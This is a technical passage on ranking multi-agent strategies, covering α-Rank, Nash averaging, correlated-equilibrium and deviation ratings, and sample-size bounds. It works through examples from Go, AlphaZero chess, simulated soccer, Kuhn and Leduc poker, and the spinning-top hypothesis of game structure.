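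With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects its user, even in a zero-sum game. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players can sometimes gain by changing together. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two of them agree always to show heads, the third, still tossing a coin, pays two points in half the games and so loses an average of one point per game.

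Equilibria are also hard to find. Computing one in a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. For some classes of two-player games, even finding an approximate equilibrium is intractable.

Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution and learning, a strategy spreads when it does better than the population average. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that this process can cycle forever, and that it can be chaotic in two-player games with as few as three strategies per player. Some learning methods approach weaker kinds of equilibrium, but only on average over time, so the agents may behave differently at any given moment.

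### How α-Rank works

Because of this failure to settle, Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked strategies by the process itself. Their method, α-Rank, simulates a population in which strategies compete and replace one another, and scores each strategy profile by the share of time the population spends in it.

It starts from the response graph, in which each profile is a point and an arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ in one player's strategy and that player does at least as well after the change. In a symmetric two-player game, a single population is enough, so the points are agents and the arrows lead from losers to winners. Following the arrows eventually leads to a sink, which is a set of profiles that are all reachable from one another, with no arrows leading out of the set. A sink with one profile is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, while a larger sink contains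 a cycle.

A game may have several sinks. Battle of the Sexes has two, both at the opera and both at the movies. To get a single ranking, α-Rank adds a small chance of moving against the arrows, using a model from evolutionary biology. Each player position has a population of m individuals, who at first all use the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches to a random alternative. Individuals then compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the more successful one. The chance that an individual with payoff f₁ copies one with payoff f₂ is:

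P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(f₁ − f₂)))

The parameter α, called the ranking intensity, controls how strongly payoffs affect copying. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over its population or dies out before the next arrives. The chance that it takes over, its fixation probability, depends on its payoff advantage Δ over the existing strategy:

ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0

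In a population of 50, a newcomer with no advantage has a 2% chance of taking over. The chance rises to about 10% if αΔ is 0.1 and to 63% if αΔ is 1. If αΔ is −0.1, it falls below 0.1%.

These probabilities fill a transition matrix C. If profiles i and j differ in exactly one player's strategy, then Cᵢⱼ = ηρ(Δ), where Δ is that player's gain from the change and η is 1 divided by the number of possible single changes. If they differ in more than one strategy, Cᵢⱼ is 0. The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ, the chance of staying put, makes each row add up to 1. The scores are the stationary distribution π, the set of long-run shares that another step leaves unchanged:

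πᵀC = πᵀ

As long as α is finite, the population can get from any profile to any other, so there is exactly one such π. With an infinite α, the population could get stuck in the first sink it reached. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore start with a small α and increase it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

The ring of three Go programs from the previous section, in which the value version beats the policy version, the policy version beats Zen and Zen beats the value version, shows what the sweep does. With win rates as payoffs and a population of 50, the shares of time are:

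| α | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 36% | 32% | 31% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At α = 0, payoffs have no effect. At α = 1, the population spends the most time with the value version, because the only program that beats it does so by a small margin and takes over slowly. At α = 100, a newcomer that beats the current program is almost certain to take over, whatever its margin, so the population spends a third of its time with each program.

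Omidshafiei and colleagues report the same pattern for a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, whose Nash equilibrium is 1/16 rock, 5/8 paper and 5/16 scissors. At intermediate values of α, paper is the most common strategy, but the final scores are one third for each strategy. In Battle of the Sexes, the two profiles in which the players meet score one half each, and the other two score zero. These scores rank combinations of strategies, so they don't show whether opera is a better strategy than movies.

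### What the scores leave out

The final α-Rank scores depend on which program does better in each pairing, not on the size of its advantage. In a symmetric game, a program that wins 51% of its games against another gets the same arrow as one that wins 99%. In poker, the number of chips won still matters because the average payoff determines the arrow's direction, but the size of that average has no further effect.

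The equal scores in biased rock-paper-scissors are therefore a bad guide to how to play. The Nash weights imply that, compared with scissors beating paper, rock beating scissors is worth ten times as much and paper beating rock five times as much. If rock's win over scissors is worth one point, a player who throws each option a third of the time loses an average of a sixth of a point per game to someone who always throws rock. Omidshafiei and colleagues stress that their method describes which strategies survive, not which to play. It still has a looser link to Nash equilibrium. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses only strategies with nonzero α-Rank weight.

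Ignoring margins also means that a small change in a close matchup can greatly change the scores. If Zen beat the value version in 49% of games instead of 60%, one arrow would change direction, and the value version's score would rise from a third to 1. With 100 games per pairing, a measured 60% is only about two standard errors above an even match. Nash averaging has a similar weakness.

Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank can also change its ranking when a copy of an agent is added. If Zen enters twice, the value version has two opponents that can replace it, so the population leaves it twice as fast. At high α, the value version's share falls from 33% to 20%, while the policy version's rises to 40% and each Zen gets 20%. The policy version now ranks above the value version, which usually beats it, although no match result has changed.

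### The dispute over running time

Omidshafiei and colleagues present α-Rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. Finding the stationary distribution takes time proportional to at most the cube of that number. The transition matrix is also sparse. With six players and four strategies each, there are 4,096 profiles, but each can change directly into only 18 others, so 99.5% of the entries are zero.

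Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *αᵅ-Rank*, object that the number of profiles is the wrong measure of a problem's size. A game with N players and k strategies each is described by a list of N × k strategies, but it has kᴺ profiles. They compare calling a method fast relative to the number of profiles to solving the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, by searching a list of every possible route. The search is fast for a list of that length, but the list is far too long for the method to be practical.

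Omidshafiei and colleagues replied that the input to α-Rank is the payoff table, which already has an entry for every profile. Their claim is correct under that definition, and Yang and colleagues accept this. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that finding the top profile from the shorter list is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that includes the travelling salesman problem. They argue that checking a proposed winner seems to take exponential time, but that would not prove NP-hardness, which requires showing that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into this one.

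Yang and colleagues estimated that building the transition matrix for 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars. Their own formula and hardware prices give a much lower figure, about $72,000. The calculation is infeasible either way, because the matrix would have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ non-zero entries, which at eight bytes each would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives. Yang and colleagues also estimated a cost of $207 million for the payoffs of the seven Go agents, but they based such figures largely on the computing used to train agents, a cost that any ranking method would share.

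Their alternative estimates the stationary distribution by sampling one profile at a time, without storing the whole matrix. A second version starts with a few strategies per player and adds best responses as it runs. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, the sampling method was about 1,000 times faster than a standard implementation of α-Rank. They also applied their approach to a physics model with 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) joint strategies. They do not claim to have removed the exponential worst case.

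The number of players limits an evaluator more than the number of agents does. α-Rank can handle many agents in a two-player game, and if the game is symmetric, its matrix needs only one row per agent. It cannot handle many players with distinct roles unless it skips most of the profiles, and neither can any other method that needs a complete payoff table.

### α-Rank as a guide for training

PSRO trains new agents to respond to a mixture of past agents, usually a Nash equilibrium. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* replaced the equilibrium with α-Rank, which gives a unique solution for any number of players.

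An example in the paper shows that the replacement does not work with ordinary best responses. In a game with five strategies, strategy X narrowly beats each of the others, so α-Rank gives it all the weight. The other four, A, B, C and D, win and lose against one another by large margins. Training starts with C, whose best response is D. The best response to D is A, and the best response to A is B. With all four in the pool, α-Rank gives a third each to A and B and a sixth each to C and D. The best response to this mixture is C, because it beats B by an enormous margin. C is already in the pool, so training stops without finding X.

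The proposed remedy is a preference-based best response, which counts opponents beaten and ignores margins:

PBR = the strategy σ that maximises Σᵢ πᵢ · 1[σ beats sᵢ]

Here πᵢ is the α-Rank weight of strategy sᵢ, and the bracket is 1 if σ beats sᵢ and 0 otherwise. In the example, B scores 1/2 and X scores 1, so training adds X. Ignoring margins is a drawback when choosing how to play, but it helps here because the search and the ranking then use the same criterion.

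For symmetric two-player games, the paper proved that this version always finds at least part of the sink. When each player has separate strategies, it can get stuck, because reaching a sink may require adding strategies that look worse than those already in the pool. If only new strategies are allowed as responses, training is guaranteed to find at least one complete sink. In randomly generated games with up to five players and 30 strategies each (24.3 million profiles), the preference-based response recovered more of the sinks than the ordinary one did.

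A preference-based response can be computed exactly only in small games. But in two-player games where every result is a win or a loss, maximising the win rate achieves the same goal, so researchers can use standard reinforcement learning instead.

The paper also compared mixtures in poker, measuring progress by the total that all players could gain by switching to best responses. This total is zero at a Nash equilibrium, which α-Rank is not designed to find, but in two-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, α-Rank did about as well as an exact Nash equilibrium. In Kuhn poker with three to five players, it progressed about as fast as an approximate Nash method based on the replicator dynamics. In three-player Leduc poker, it made the fastest progress, and for much of the training the approximate Nash method did worse than weighting all past agents equally. The results are averages of only two runs.

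Another method in the comparison, rectified Nash, failed because the players' roles were unequal. Balduzzi and colleagues designed it for symmetric games, and it trains each agent only against opponents that the agent beats. In two-player Kuhn poker, the first player's trained agents could beat only the second player's random starting strategy, so the first player kept learning the same response to it. The second player then had nothing new to respond to, and training stalled after five distinct strategies.

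In three-a-side soccer, the eight best agents from training with α-Rank clearly outperformed the eight best from training with equal weights. The two schemes also used different ratings to decide which agents to keep, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. The paper describes the soccer results as preliminary.

### Ratings from correlated equilibria

Marris and colleagues returned to equilibria but chose a kind that is easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player what to do, and no player can gain by disobeying. In Battle of the Sexes, the mediator could toss a coin and send both players to the opera or both to the movies. Each would get 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 when they randomise separately. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker because players must decide whether to obey before they hear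 their instructions.

The conditions for both are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the profiles, so standard optimisation methods can find a solution. There may still be many equilibria, and Marris and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as the conditions allow. They then rate each strategy by its expected payoff when the mediator recommends it:

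r(a) = Σ_b G(a, b) σ(b | a)

Here b is a combination of the other players' strategies, G is the payoff, and σ(b | a) is the probability of b when the mediator recommends a. In a two-player zero-sum game, the method reduces to Nash averaging. In Battle of the Sexes with the coin-tossing mediator, player 1's ratings are 3 for opera and 2 for movies.

Strategies in a cycle get equal ratings, as they should if none is better overall. Marris and colleagues tested this on a biased rock-paper-scissors game in which rock always beats scissors, paper beats rock 80% of the time and scissors beats paper 70% of the time. Rock has the highest average win rate, 0.567, and scissors the lowest, 0.400, but all three have an equilibrium rating of 0.5. α-Rank gives them equal shares of time, but using those shares as the weights in this formula produces the same unequal averages.

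A strategy that the mediator never recommends has no rating under this formula. Marris and colleagues avoid this with a slightly relaxed equilibrium that gives every profile some probability. A more serious problem is that ratings based on maximum entropy are not clone-invariant. Copying a strategy adds more profiles to spread the probability over, which can change the chosen equilibrium and every rating based on it.

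### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It also uses coarse correlated equilibria, but it rates a strategy by what a player would gain by ignoring the mediator and always using that strategy:

δ(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G(a′, a₋) − G(a)]

In this formula, a is a full profile, G is the player's payoff, and a₋ is the part of the profile that belongs to the other players. In an equilibrium no gain is positive, so the best possible rating is 0. The calculation has three steps:

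1. Choose the probabilities σ that make the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies whose gains cannot go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every one has a rating.

In Battle of the Sexes, the solution is a fair coin toss, and player 1 averages 2.5 by following the coin. Always going to the opera would average 1.5, so opera has a rating of −1. Always going to the movies would average 1, for a rating of −1.5. The ratings are reversed for player 2, so each role has its own ranking, with opera first for player 1 and last for player 2.

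Adding a copy of a strategy does not change these ratings, because the copy always has the same gain as the original and splitting probability between the two does not change which gains are possible. Adding a mixture of existing strategies also leaves the original ratings unchanged. Several equilibria may lead to the same ratings, so there is no need to choose between them.

Marris and colleagues demonstrated this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose heavily if they make the same choice. They filled a population with random mixtures of the three options. Average payoffs favoured scissors when most of the mixtures were close to paper, but rock when the sample was unbiased. The deviation ratings were equal in both cases.

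They also tested whether the ratings can guide improvement. Starting with eight random strategies per player, they repeatedly discarded the lowest-rated quarter and replaced it with new random strategies. Both average payoffs and deviation ratings moved the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game.

The method can also rank agents across tasks, and it avoids one of the objections to Nash averaging, that the hardest tasks determine the whole ranking. Marris and colleagues set up a three-player game from results on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Two players each choose a model and try to outscore each other, while the third chooses a task and gains from any difference in score, whichever model is ahead. On data from August 2024, four models with different strengths tied for first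 place. Elo ratings nearly matched those based on average scores, and neither method produced this tie.

Deviation ratings also become harder to compute as the number of profiles grows. Each step is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time, but σ has an entry for every profile, so Yang and colleagues' objection to α-Rank applies here too. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings can also jump suddenly, as they do in Nash averaging.

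## Win-rate tables: Go, chess, soccer and poker agents ranked by several methods

In theory, ranking methods should agree when one agent beats all the others and disagree when the leading agents beat one another in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The Go, chess, soccer and poker tables include both cases.

### Go: one agent takes the whole score

Omidshafiei and colleagues ran α-Rank on the win rates that AlphaGo's developers had published for seven versions of the program. The full version, with rollouts, a value network and a policy network, scored 1 and the other six scored 0. The response graph had no cycles, and its arrows led from every other version to the full one.

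The six zeros leave most of the table unranked. The value-only and policy-only versions share second place, even though the value-only version beat the policy-only version in 70% of games. To rank the rest, an evaluator could remove the winner and run α-Rank again.

Adding the commercial program Zen creates the ring that Tuyls and colleagues found among Zen, the value version and the policy version. As with Nash averaging, the ring would not affect the scores, because the full version also beats Zen and would still receive the entire score.

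The cycle also shows that results among closely related agents can look more orderly than the game is. The AlphaGo versions all share components, and the cycle appeared only when an unrelated program joined them, so testing AlphaGo only against its own variants would not have revealed it.

### Chess: the last snapshot leads, but not by much

For chess, Omidshafiei and colleagues used the win rates between 56 snapshots of AlphaZero. These were the top eight:

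| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |
| 90.3% | 0.00 |
| 93.3% | 0.00 |

More training usually meant a higher rank, but there were exceptions. The snapshot from 86.4% of training came fifth, ahead of three later ones in the table. It may not have beaten them, because at a high ranking intensity an agent earns a positive score by beating at least one member of the leading group. The 86.4% snapshot could have done that while losing to the 88.8% one.

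The last snapshot led with a score of 0.39. At a high enough intensity, it would have scored 1 if it had beaten all 55 others, so either it failed to beat at least one of them or the intensity was too low to separate nearly even matches. The exact split of scores among the late snapshots means little, because α-Rank is sensitive to near-copies.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also computed α-Rank and the equilibrium used in Nash averaging at successive points in training, including only the snapshots that existed at each point. Both methods put most of their weight on recent snapshots, which suggests that AlphaZero mostly kept improving. But some older snapshots lost their weight and later regained it, sometimes more than once.

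A snapshot that has dropped out can return when wins form a ring. For example, snapshot A drops out when B beats it, then comes back when a later snapshot C beats B but loses to A.

The two methods gave some snapshots different weights, but the numbers are not directly comparable because only α-Rank's weights are ratings. The leader's α-Rank weight is nearly eight times that of the fifth-placed snapshot.

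### Soccer: three methods, three different results

Liu and colleagues took ten teams that they had trained under various schemes and collected a million matches between them. If the 45 pairings were equally common, each pair met about 22,000 times, and the standard error of each win rate was only about a third of a percentage point. Chance therefore explains very little of the disagreement between the methods:

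| Team | Elo | Nash averaging | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1016 (5th) | Tied for 1st | 0.17 (2nd) |
| **B** | 1084 (1st) | Tied for 1st | 0.16 (3rd) |
| **C** | 1069 (2nd) | Tied for 1st | 0.42 (1st) |

B's Elo rating is 68 points higher than A's, so B should score about 60% against A under the standard formula (Liu and colleagues give 62%). But A won or drew 59.7% of their matches.

These two figures could both be right, because the second includes draws. If more than 19.4% of the matches were draws, A lost more often than it won, and B was the better team. The draw threshold is 42.2% for B's 71.1% against C and 30.6% for C's 65.3% against A, the other two results in the apparent ring.

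Goal differences avoid the problem. Because a match ends at the first goal, the average difference is the share of matches won minus the share lost. Nash averaging also treats draws as neutral, because it requires payoffs in which one team's gain is the other's loss.

The Nash result is itself evidence of a ring. Let x be A's average margin over B, y be B's over C, and z be C's over A, with negative numbers for losses. If the equilibrium gives the teams weights a, b and c, all three must break even against it:

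xb = zc, xa = yc, za = yb

Since the weights are positive, x, y and z must all have the same sign or all be zero. So if an equilibrium consists of exactly these three teams, they form a ring unless all three pairings are even.

Liu and colleagues call Elo's prediction that B should beat A incorrect, which fits a ring in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The equations don't determine this direction, but the ring could run the other way only if the share of draws exceeded all three thresholds, including 42.2% between B and C.

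Omidshafiei and colleagues ran α-Rank on the goal differences and found many cycles. Six teams had positive scores: the three above, G (0.14), J (0.07) and F (0.04). The other four scored zero. The six form a sink, which no arrow leaves, so each of the other four must have lost to all six.

α-Rank's list is longer because the method ignores margins. G could be on it because it narrowly beat one of the leading teams, but Nash averaging would still give G no weight if it lost more heavily to the others. Liu and colleagues wanted a small set of varied test opponents, and the three Nash teams are a sensible choice for that. Someone deciding which teams to discard might prefer α-Rank's list, because it keeps every team that can beat one of the leaders.

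The ranking of Liu and colleagues' newer teams also depended on their opponents. In a second tournament, the best teams from five training populations played 50,000 matches against each other. The team with the highest Elo rating in that tournament did not have the best final result against A, B and C; a simpler design did better. Liu and colleagues concluded that the newer teams were less varied than the three test opponents. A high rating within such a pool may be a poor predictor of results against other styles of play.

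### Poker: ranking whole line-ups

The Kuhn poker strategies come from rounds 0 to 3 of fictitious play, where round 0 is random play. Each seat has its own strategies, so α-Rank scores profiles, which contain one strategy per seat. In the three-player game, the profile (2, 3, 3), in which the first player uses the strategy from round 2 and the other two use those from round 3, came first with a score of 0.22. The profile with all three round-3 strategies came second with 0.14.

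A high score means that the simulated population often reaches this combination of three strategies or is slow to leave it, because few changes by a single player would increase that player's winnings. It does not mean that the strategies are good for all the players who use them, since Kuhn poker is zero-sum and one player's winnings come from the others.

A reader who wants to compare strategies can add up the scores of the profiles in which each one appears. The 12 highest-scoring profiles account for 0.84 of the total in the three-player game, divided as follows:

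| Seat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.74 |

The newest strategy clearly leads in the third seat but only ties its predecessor in the first. Random play does not appear in any of the 12 profiles.

With four players, the scores are spread more thinly over 256 profiles. The leader, (3, 3, 3, 2), scored 0.08, and the profile with all four round-3 strategies came fifth with 0.06. Among the 12 highest-scoring profiles, those with the fourth player's round-3 strategy total only 0.14, compared with 0.22 for round 2 and 0.24 for round 1. This doesn't necessarily mean that training failed, because each new strategy in fictitious play responds to the average of the old ones and may do poorly against the opponents' new strategies.

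In the Leduc poker table, whose strategies come from PSRO, the profile in which both players use their earliest strategies scored 1. This means it is the only sink and neither player could gain by switching to a later strategy. Tuyls and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with the replicator dynamics. The result is odd because PSRO is supposed to add stronger strategies. Its responses in Leduc are only approximate, so the early rounds of training may have failed to find an improvement.

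These tables can be used to check whether a method handles unequal seats and more than two players, but they provide little evidence about large games. The Leduc implementation has 936 information states (situations a player can tell apart), and a strategy must specify what to do in each one its player could face. Three strategies per player are therefore a tiny sample of the possibilities, and they are unlikely to be representative because they all come from the first few rounds of a single method.

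Wellman and colleagues describe such partial coverage as typical of empirical games. Playing more matches between the same strategies does not increase the coverage. In Leduc poker, for example, a thousand more hands would provide no data on a bluff that none of the strategies uses.

### What one reversed result can do

If an agent's true win rate against another is p, the standard error of its measured win rate after n games without draws is:

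√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is five percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about ten points on each side. If the stronger agent's true win rate is 55%, the weaker agent will come out ahead in about one in six 100-game matches, counting half of the ties. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 270 games, or about 6,800 if the true win rate were 51%.

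Such errors matter most to methods that use only the direction of each result. Imagine ten agents in a perfect order, in which each beats all those below it. At a high ranking intensity, α-Rank gives the first agent a score of 1. Reversing a single result can have very different effects:

| Reversed result | New α-Rank scores |
|---|---|
| Second beats first | Second gets 1, everyone else 0 |
| Third beats first | First, second and third get 1/3 each |
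| Tenth beats first | First 0.47, second 0.26, third 0.09, tenth 0.06, the others less |
| Tenth beats ninth | No change |

In the third row, one upset puts all ten agents in a single sink. The tenth agent then gets a share of the leader's large score and moves up to fourth place, ahead of the fourth to ninth agents, all of which beat it.

In the chess table, the AlphaZero snapshot from 86.4% of training similarly ranks above several later snapshots, with a score of 0.05. A single close win over a leading snapshot could explain this, whether the win came from a real difference in style or only from chance.

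The same error would barely change Elo ratings. If the leader's measured win rate against the tenth agent fell from 51% to 49%, its average win rate over nine opponents would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

Tuyls and colleagues showed that noise in the payoff table has a bounded effect on a Nash equilibrium. If no entry is wrong by more than ε, an equilibrium of the measured game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the exact game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. This is because switching gains nothing in the measured game, and noise can overstate the current strategy's payoff by at most ε and understate the alternative's by at most ε.

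The guarantee depends on the largest error in the table, which tends to be bigger in larger tables. With 1,540 pairings, 100 games per pairing and true win rates near 50%, the largest error would probably be about 17 points. The bound would then allow a gain of 34 points, making it too loose to be much use.

### How many matches a ranking needs

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), calculated how many games are enough to get every arrow in the response graph right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the graph is correct if every profile has more than N games, where:

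N = 8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

Here M is the largest possible size of a payoff, |S| is the number of profiles and K is the number of players. Δ is the smallest amount by which any player's average payoff changes when that player switches strategy.

If ten agents can play on either side of a two-player game, there are 100 profiles. With a win scored as 1/2, a loss as −1/2 and a 10% risk of error, the formula requires about 6,600 games per profile, or 660,000 in total, when Δ is 0.05. It requires 25 times as many when Δ is 0.01. Adding agents has much less effect on the number of games per profile, because the number of profiles appears only inside the logarithm, but each new profile needs its own games.

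The formula is of limited practical use because nobody knows the smallest difference before playing the games. It also demands the same number of games for every profile, even though a few hundred may be plenty for a one-sided match. Rowland and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, that decides where to play next:

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
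2. Pick a profile from a pair that is still unresolved, and play one game.
3. Update that profile's average payoff and confidence interval.
4. Remove a pair from the list when its two intervals no longer overlap.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

They proved that, with suitably chosen intervals, the resulting graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the two payoffs in a pair are never exactly equal, because the algorithm might never stop if they were.

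In the second step, the algorithm can choose at random, favour profiles with few games, or favour profiles that appear in many unresolved pairs. It can also stay with one pair until that pair is resolved, which is the version Rowland and colleagues discuss most.

The algorithm was tested on random two-player games, the soccer data and three-player Kuhn poker with three strategies per player. New matches were simulated by drawing random wins and losses, with the payoffs in each table as the probabilities. Each estimated graph could then be compared with the correct one, but any errors in the tables were treated as correct.

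In the random games, slightly relaxing the confidence intervals let the algorithm play only about a tenth as many games and still make few mistakes. Soccer was harder, and the versions with unrelaxed intervals reached the limit of 100,000 games. The algorithm treated the two sides as separate players, each with 45 pairs of teams to compare against each of ten opponents, which made 900 comparisons over 100 profiles.

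In soccer, requiring more certainty about each pair sometimes produced more errors overall. With a very small δ, the algorithm spent most of its games on a few difficult pairs and left many others unresolved. With a larger δ, it moved on sooner, and the total number of wrong arrows fell. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better to accept some doubt about each pair. Using the soccer table's symmetry would also help, because only 45 pairings have to be played.

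Poker rankings varied more from run to run than soccer rankings. Rowland and colleagues suggest this is because more of the payoff differences in poker were close to zero. With a lower ranking intensity, close results matter less, and about 1,000 games per profile gave reasonably accurate scores in both soccer and poker.

When payoffs remain uncertain, an evaluator can report a range for each score. Rowland and colleagues start with upper and lower bounds on every payoff and look for the highest and lowest α-Rank scores consistent with them. An agent's score is the inverse of the average time the population takes to return to it, so the search becomes a shortest-path problem that standard methods can solve. In the example with ten perfectly ordered agents, uncertainty about the result between the first and tenth would give the leader a range from 0.47 to 1.

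### Choosing the next comparison

In the same example, reversing a single pairing can change the top score only if that pairing is one of the nine that involve the first agent. An evaluator who wants to identify the winner should run more games for those nine than for the other 36, but has to find out which agent is first along the way.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares 17 algorithms for ranking agents that perform tasks instead of playing one another. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The error measure combines mistakes about which agents belong in the top k with mistakes about their order, and it is averaged over all rounds to favor algorithms that learn quickly.

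One set of experiments used artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task had its own ranking of the agents, scattered around a single true ranking. Another simulated scores for eight agents on 57 Atari games from published averages and standard deviations. These were the average errors for the top three places after 10,000 rounds:

| Algorithm | Artificial, similar tasks | Artificial, varied tasks | Atari |
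|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all data | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization rates agents so that their order disagrees with as few observed comparisons as possible. It does this by minimizing a smooth approximation to the number of disagreements. Proportional representation concentrates on a small set of tasks chosen to reflect the range of task rankings. The table uses the version of each method that refits to all the data so far, except for Nash averaging on Atari, where the figure comes from a version that updates after each round.

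Elo was never the best method but did fairly well throughout. Simple averaging did extremely well on the artificial data but terribly on Atari, even with every game's scores rescaled to the same range. Nash averaging did badly everywhere, because the rankings on the few tasks its adversary weights most heavily may differ greatly from the overall ranking.

These results depend on which ranking is treated as true. The Atari experiment had no independent true ranking, so *Active Evaluation of General Agents* used the order that disagrees least with the rankings from the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization has an advantage because it ranks agents by nearly the same criterion. Nash averaging uses a different criterion, so its large error reflects that difference as much as slow learning.

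The study also gives only indirect evidence about choosing matches, because most of the 17 algorithms pick both tasks and agents at random. It mainly compares ways of turning random samples into a ranking. The true ranking was always a single order, so the experiments did not test how Elo ranks agents that form a ring like the one among the soccer teams.

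## Where cycles occur: the spinning-top hypothesis and its tests

How much cycles harm a ranking depends on where they occur. If only mediocre agents formed them, an evaluator could still put the best agents in a single order. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that most games people enjoy have roughly this structure. Their hypothesis is that cycles are few among the worst strategies, many at middling strength and few again near the top. If a game's strategies were stacked by transitive strength, with the width at each height showing the number of cycles there, the stack would look like a spinning top.

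Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people keep playing a game only if practice lets them beat less experienced opponents, which requires a strong transitive component. A game is also more interesting if different styles counter one another, which produces cycles. They expect skill to matter more than style as players improve, so the stack narrows towards the top. It also narrows at the bottom, because very few strategies lose to all the others.

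### Long cycles from signalling

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain enormous cycles. The proof uses strategies that signal to each other through their moves. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible. Choosing one of eight moves, for example, sends three bits. The proof then works like this:

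1. Take up to 2ⁿ strategies, number them, and write down any table of wins and losses between them.
2. Have each strategy use its opening moves to spell out its own number.
3. Have each strategy read the opponent's number from the board and look up the result in the table.
4. Have both play the moves that lead to that result, with the intended loser cooperating.

Since the table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for any win-loss pattern among 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the first move decides the result.

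Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The two players can each fill their own half of the board, leaving the centre point empty. Each half has 180 points, and the order in which a player fills them can encode more than 1,000 bits, enough to identify the player's strategy to the opponent. A table fixed in advance lists which strategy beats which. Black then resigns if the table requires a loss, or plays the centre stone if it requires a win. For StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that a player can send 36,000 bits by making 60 tiny movements a second for ten minutes.

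This proves that long cycles exist, but not that games are shaped like spinning tops. The same construction gives 47 tic-tac-toe strategies in perfect order. Hardly any human would use the signalling strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle because the strategies aren't designed to win or lose consistently, but the theorem doesn't establish that placement.

To connect cycles with strength, Czarnecki and colleagues recalculated the tic-tac-toe bound for players that search a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the search got deeper, but it is only a lower bound, so the true number of cycles need not fall with it. In a small game they designed, players can send two bits, which guarantees a cycle of only four strategies. Yet the game's 161 strategies include groups of 40 with no overall winner.

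### Layers and the size of a training population

A simplified model, the layered game, links the spinning-top shape to training. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so each cycle lies within a single layer. The layers widen and then narrow from bottom to top.

Suppose a training scheme keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current ones. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the population eventually reaches the top if it is large enough. If it starts below the widest layer, a population as large as that layer is enough. If it starts higher up, it only has to be as large as the lowest layer that contains one of its members.

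For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer, and a fourth strategy above them beats all three. Naive self-play, which has a population of one, can cycle within the lower layer forever. Only the fourth strategy can beat a population that contains all three, so the next addition has to be an improvement.

In Go, a training run that starts with the weakest strategies can't realistically get this guarantee. The cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies has to fit in one layer, so the widest layer contains at least that many. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that successful projects avoid the problem by starting with stronger strategies. Search, a suitable network design and imitation of human games all exclude many weak and strange strategies before self-play begins. They also point out that measuring the widest layer would require searching the whole game tree, which would itself solve the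 game. The theorem helps to explain why varied populations, such as AlphaStar's league, are useful, but developers can't use it to work out how many agents to train.

### Nash clustering

Real strategies seldom fall into such clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. The first cluster contains every strategy with any weight in the table's Nash equilibrium (the most evenly spread one, as in Nash averaging). To find each later cluster, they remove the previous one and solve the game again, as Lanctot and colleagues do to turn voting lotteries into rankings.

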